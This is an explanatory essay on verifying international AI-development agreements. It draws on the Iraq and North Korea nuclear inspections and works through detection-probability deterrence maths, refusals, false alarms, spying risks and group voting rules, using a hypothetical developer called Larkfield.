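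After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team of more than 1,000 people, searched the country without needing Iraq's permission. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. It found a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions but no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. It also judged that Saddam Hussein had hoped to rebuild some capabilities once sanctions ended.

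The inspectors had been right about Iraq's nuclear programme, but a correct conclusion about a whole country can still miss small items. In 2014 Iraq reported some kilograms of undeclared uranium compounds in Mosul, an amount far below the IAEA's significant quantity. The agency had apparently not known about them when it gave Iraq its "broader conclusion" in 2012.

In March 2003, governments disagreed about the uncertainty that remained over Iraq. Some wanted inspections to continue, while others, according to a United Nations summary of the debate, insisted that Iraq had not made the strategic decision to comply and was disarming only under threat of force. Iraq's record of lying gave the second group good reason to start with a high estimate of the probability that it was hiding something. But Kelley writes that much of the information governments supplied in 2002 repeated suspicions that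 inspectors had settled a decade earlier. Reports that share one old source should count as a single report.

Some officials also took the lack of evidence as a sign of skilful concealment. Anyone who reasons this way cannot learn from a search, because finding weapons would confirm the suspicion and finding none would not weaken it. Governments can guard against this by agreeing, before the inspections begin, which results would lower their estimate of the likelihood that weapons are hidden.

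Iraq's destroyed stocks suggest that a developer that has secretly trained a model should have to declare it first and delete it only after inspectors have examined the records. If Larkfield regrets training such a model and deletes the weights and logs without declaring it, it may truthfully say that no copy survives, but it has destroyed the evidence that could have shown this. Kelley draws a similar lesson from the inspectors' own mistakes. In the early 1990s they destroyed some Iraqi equipment before studying it properly, and Iraq later refused to answer questions about it, saying they should have known what they were destroying.

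### When evasion pays

A search does not have to find every project in order to deter people from starting one. Suppose a hidden model would bring its developer a gain G if it escaped detection and a penalty L if it did not. If p is the chance of being caught, the expected result of cheating is:

(1 − p) × G − p × L

This is negative, so evasion does not pay, when:

p > G ÷ (G + L)

If Larkfield expects a hidden model to be worth $1 billion and the penalty is $4 billion, a detection probability just above 20% is enough to deter it. If it expects the model to give it a dominant position worth $36 billion, the same penalty deters it only if the detection probability is above 90%. Governments could bring that threshold back to 20% only by raising the penalty to $144 billion, which might be more than everything the company owns.

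Parshall, who takes the condition from a 1996 textbook on verification by Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty, argues that inspectors should set their detection target according to how the evader sees the risks and rewards. A developer that expects governments to impose the penalty only half the time will treat a $4 billion penalty as $2 billion, which raises the required chance of detection in the first case from 20% to 33%.

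Between countries, the penalty for cheating may only be losing the benefits of an agreement. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rivals that have paused AI development. In a worked example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds, and 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and resumes the race. A country that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught, so a detection probability of about 32% (0.7 ÷ 2.2) removes the incentive to cheat. Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, so the 32% is not an estimate for any real agreement.

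Inspectors also have to detect a secret project before it succeeds. In Gan's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause. Because both countries keep adding computing capacity, the lagging country would need only 8.6 months if it started a year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it started two years in. Inspections that had a 32% chance of exposing the project within 12 months would have only about a 17% chance within 5.7 months. The inspectors would have to roughly double their effort to keep the same deterrent.

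### After an ambiguous signal

Investigators are more likely to find a discrepancy than a secret data centre with the chips running, which they will rarely find. An example would be 5,000 processors that a supplier delivered to Larkfield but that do not appear at any declared site. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly costly responses to such a discrepancy.

Inspectors would usually begin by asking Larkfield for an explanation. They should set a short deadline and ask for something they can check, such as serial numbers and a warehouse address. Because asking also warns Larkfield, they should copy any records held by suppliers and electricity companies before they ask.

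If the developer's answer is unconvincing, inspectors can interview more staff and sample more jobs in the suspicious area. They can also ask for deeper access than the rules normally allow. They might get more detail from a test that usually reports only a pass or a fail, and might eventually read some of the code themselves. An unannounced visit is most useful when the developer could move the evidence. If the missing processors would fit in a few lorries, inspectors may need to visit before asking about them.

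In serious cases, inspectors could demand that the developer switch off a cluster while they investigate. At $2 per chip-hour, a week's pause at Larkfield's main data centre would waste about $13 million of computing, so inspectors would need good grounds. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings. Without these, a developer could build up a large violation from many small ones, none of them clear enough to punish.

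An international agreement would need to check for hidden AI development quickly. Under the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, any member could raise a concern and request a challenge inspection, and an Executive Council would rule within hours or days. They hope this would be fast enough that governments would wait for a ruling before acting on their own, though they accept that no treaty can force them to wait.

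### What a refusal proves

Refusing an inspection is suspicious only if honest developers would usually accept it. Suppose 10% of developers have a hidden project, and 80% of those would refuse a particular request. If 20% of honest developers would also refuse, because they fear losing trade secrets, a refusal raises the chance of a hidden project from 10% to about 31%. If inspectors instead offer to read the files in a locked room and take nothing away, perhaps only 2% of honest developers would refuse. A refusal would then raise the chance to about 82%, assuming 80% of developers with a hidden project would still refuse.

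North Korea's and Iraq's refusals to admit nuclear inspectors looked similar, and interpreting them required other evidence. North Korea barred inspectors from two suspected waste stores in 1993, after its plutonium samples had already contradicted its declaration. Iraq kept inspectors out from 1998 to 2002, but when they returned they found that it had not restarted its nuclear programme.

Punishing a refusal as a breach in its own right is fairer than treating it as proof of a secret project, and it gives honest developers a strong reason to cooperate.

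### False alarms and spying

When hidden projects are rare, most alarms may be false. Suppose ten of 1,000 sites have hidden projects, and inspectors check every site with a method that flags 90% of guilty sites and 5% of innocent ones. It would flag nine guilty sites and about 50 innocent ones, so about 15% of the alarms would be real. Punishing owners after this first alarm would therefore mostly punish innocent people. A second, independent check of the flagged sites, with the same accuracy, would leave about eight guilty sites and two or three innocent ones.

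Kelley gives examples from Iraq. Contamination at the IAEA spoiled several environmental samples, which led to false accusations. After hearing rumours that a large dam near Mosul concealed nuclear construction, the inspectors brought in an American dam specialist, who found nothing suspicious. French military divers searched the Tigris for the water intakes of a reactor supposedly hidden under a housing complex and also found nothing.

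In an agreement between rivals, a false alarm could do much more harm than wasting an inspection trip. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by a co-author of a proposed US–China slowdown, describes a breakdown of the deal as a more likely cause of failure than a covert project. A government that responds to every anomaly by resuming development could start the race that the inspections were meant to prevent.

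Inspections can also serve as cover for spying. Kelley reports that almost all the American inspectors on the early Iraq teams came from the intelligence branch of the US Department of Energy. Intelligence officers briefed inspectors in Bahrain before they entered Iraq and debriefed them when they left. The inspectors' intelligence expertise helped expose the weapons programme, but it also gave Iraq reason to see them as agents of a hostile government.

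AI inspections could reveal much more than violations. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) notes that even summary records of chip use might show how often a company runs experiments, or how quickly a country could mobilise its computing in a crisis. Better analysis may later extract more from stored records. An inspected country that fears this withholds data, which makes its rival less certain and more insistent on access. Daley suggests letting the inspected side check exactly what inspectors collect, keep and pass on.

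The trade-off between finding hidden work and protecting companies' secrets is especially sharp for human inspectors. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that countries need not wait for spy-proof technology, because American and Chinese inspectors could work inside leading AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. They would have a good chance of noticing a secret project there, but they would also see many of the companies' most valuable ideas.

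A government could also misuse inspections to control its own AI industry. If officials hold every developer's records and can switch off its chips, they could threaten a company for reasons unrelated to safety. Baker and colleagues recommend limiting inspections to large-scale computing and requiring approval from several parties before anyone uses monitoring equipment to enforce the rules.

### Who decides

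Inspectors can estimate how likely they were to miss something, but governments have to decide how much risk to accept. In 1963, earthquake sensors could not always distinguish a small underground nuclear test from a natural tremor. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

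When several governments judge the evidence together, their voting rule for retaliation affects both the credibility of deterrence and the risk of escalation. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) examines this trade-off. Suppose four governments independently assess a suspected violation, and each recognises a real violation 80% of the time and wrongly sees one 10% of the time when there is none.

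| Votes needed to act | Chance of acting on a real violation | Chance of acting on a false one |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99.8% | 34% |
| Two | 97% | 5% |
| Three | 82% | 0.4% |
| Four | 41% | 0.01% |

Requiring only one vote makes wrongful punishment likely, while requiring all four gives every government a veto, including a violator or its ally. Requiring two or three works much better here, but only because the governments judge independently. Four votes may provide little more evidence than one if all four governments rely on the same intelligence report, as some did over Iraq.

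The number of votes required can also depend on how serious the response is. Two governments might be enough to order an inspection, which is cheap and reversible, while sanctions might need three.

### Whether imperfect detection is enough

Supporters of deterrence point out that a violator has to worry about being caught even if inspectors would probably miss the project. The history of nuclear arms control offers some support for this argument. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest inspection systems for non-proliferation, US–Soviet arms limits and nuclear test bans, although weaker earlier systems had missed serious violations. But that record includes only failures that somebody later discovered, and few states tried to cheat under the strongest systems.

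The opposing view is that a single missed project could defeat the purpose of an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a search successful only if no facility above the agreed threshold remains unknown. Once a company has trained and copied a dangerous model, it may be too late for any remedy, however large the fine. In Gan's example, a 32% detection rate removes the incentive to cheat, but 68% of attempts would still succeed. Cutting that share to 5% would take about eight times as much monitoring, which is more than four times the amount either country would be willing to pay for.

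The 68% is the chance that a secret project succeeds if somebody attempts one. If deterrence reduced the chance of an attempt to 5%, the chance of a successful secret project would be about 3%. That might be acceptable for a rule requiring developers to report their models, since a missed report can be corrected later. It is much harder to accept for a ban on systems that might escape human control, where the governments most likely to cheat are those that expect to gain the most, which makes them the hardest to deter.

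Tracking new chips could narrow the disagreement. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if every new chip went to a monitored site, investigators would need to search only for chips that were already hidden when the agreement began. Those chips would gradually wear out, and investigators would have another chance to find them with each search. However, better training methods would let developers train more capable models on the surviving chips, so early searches would matter most.
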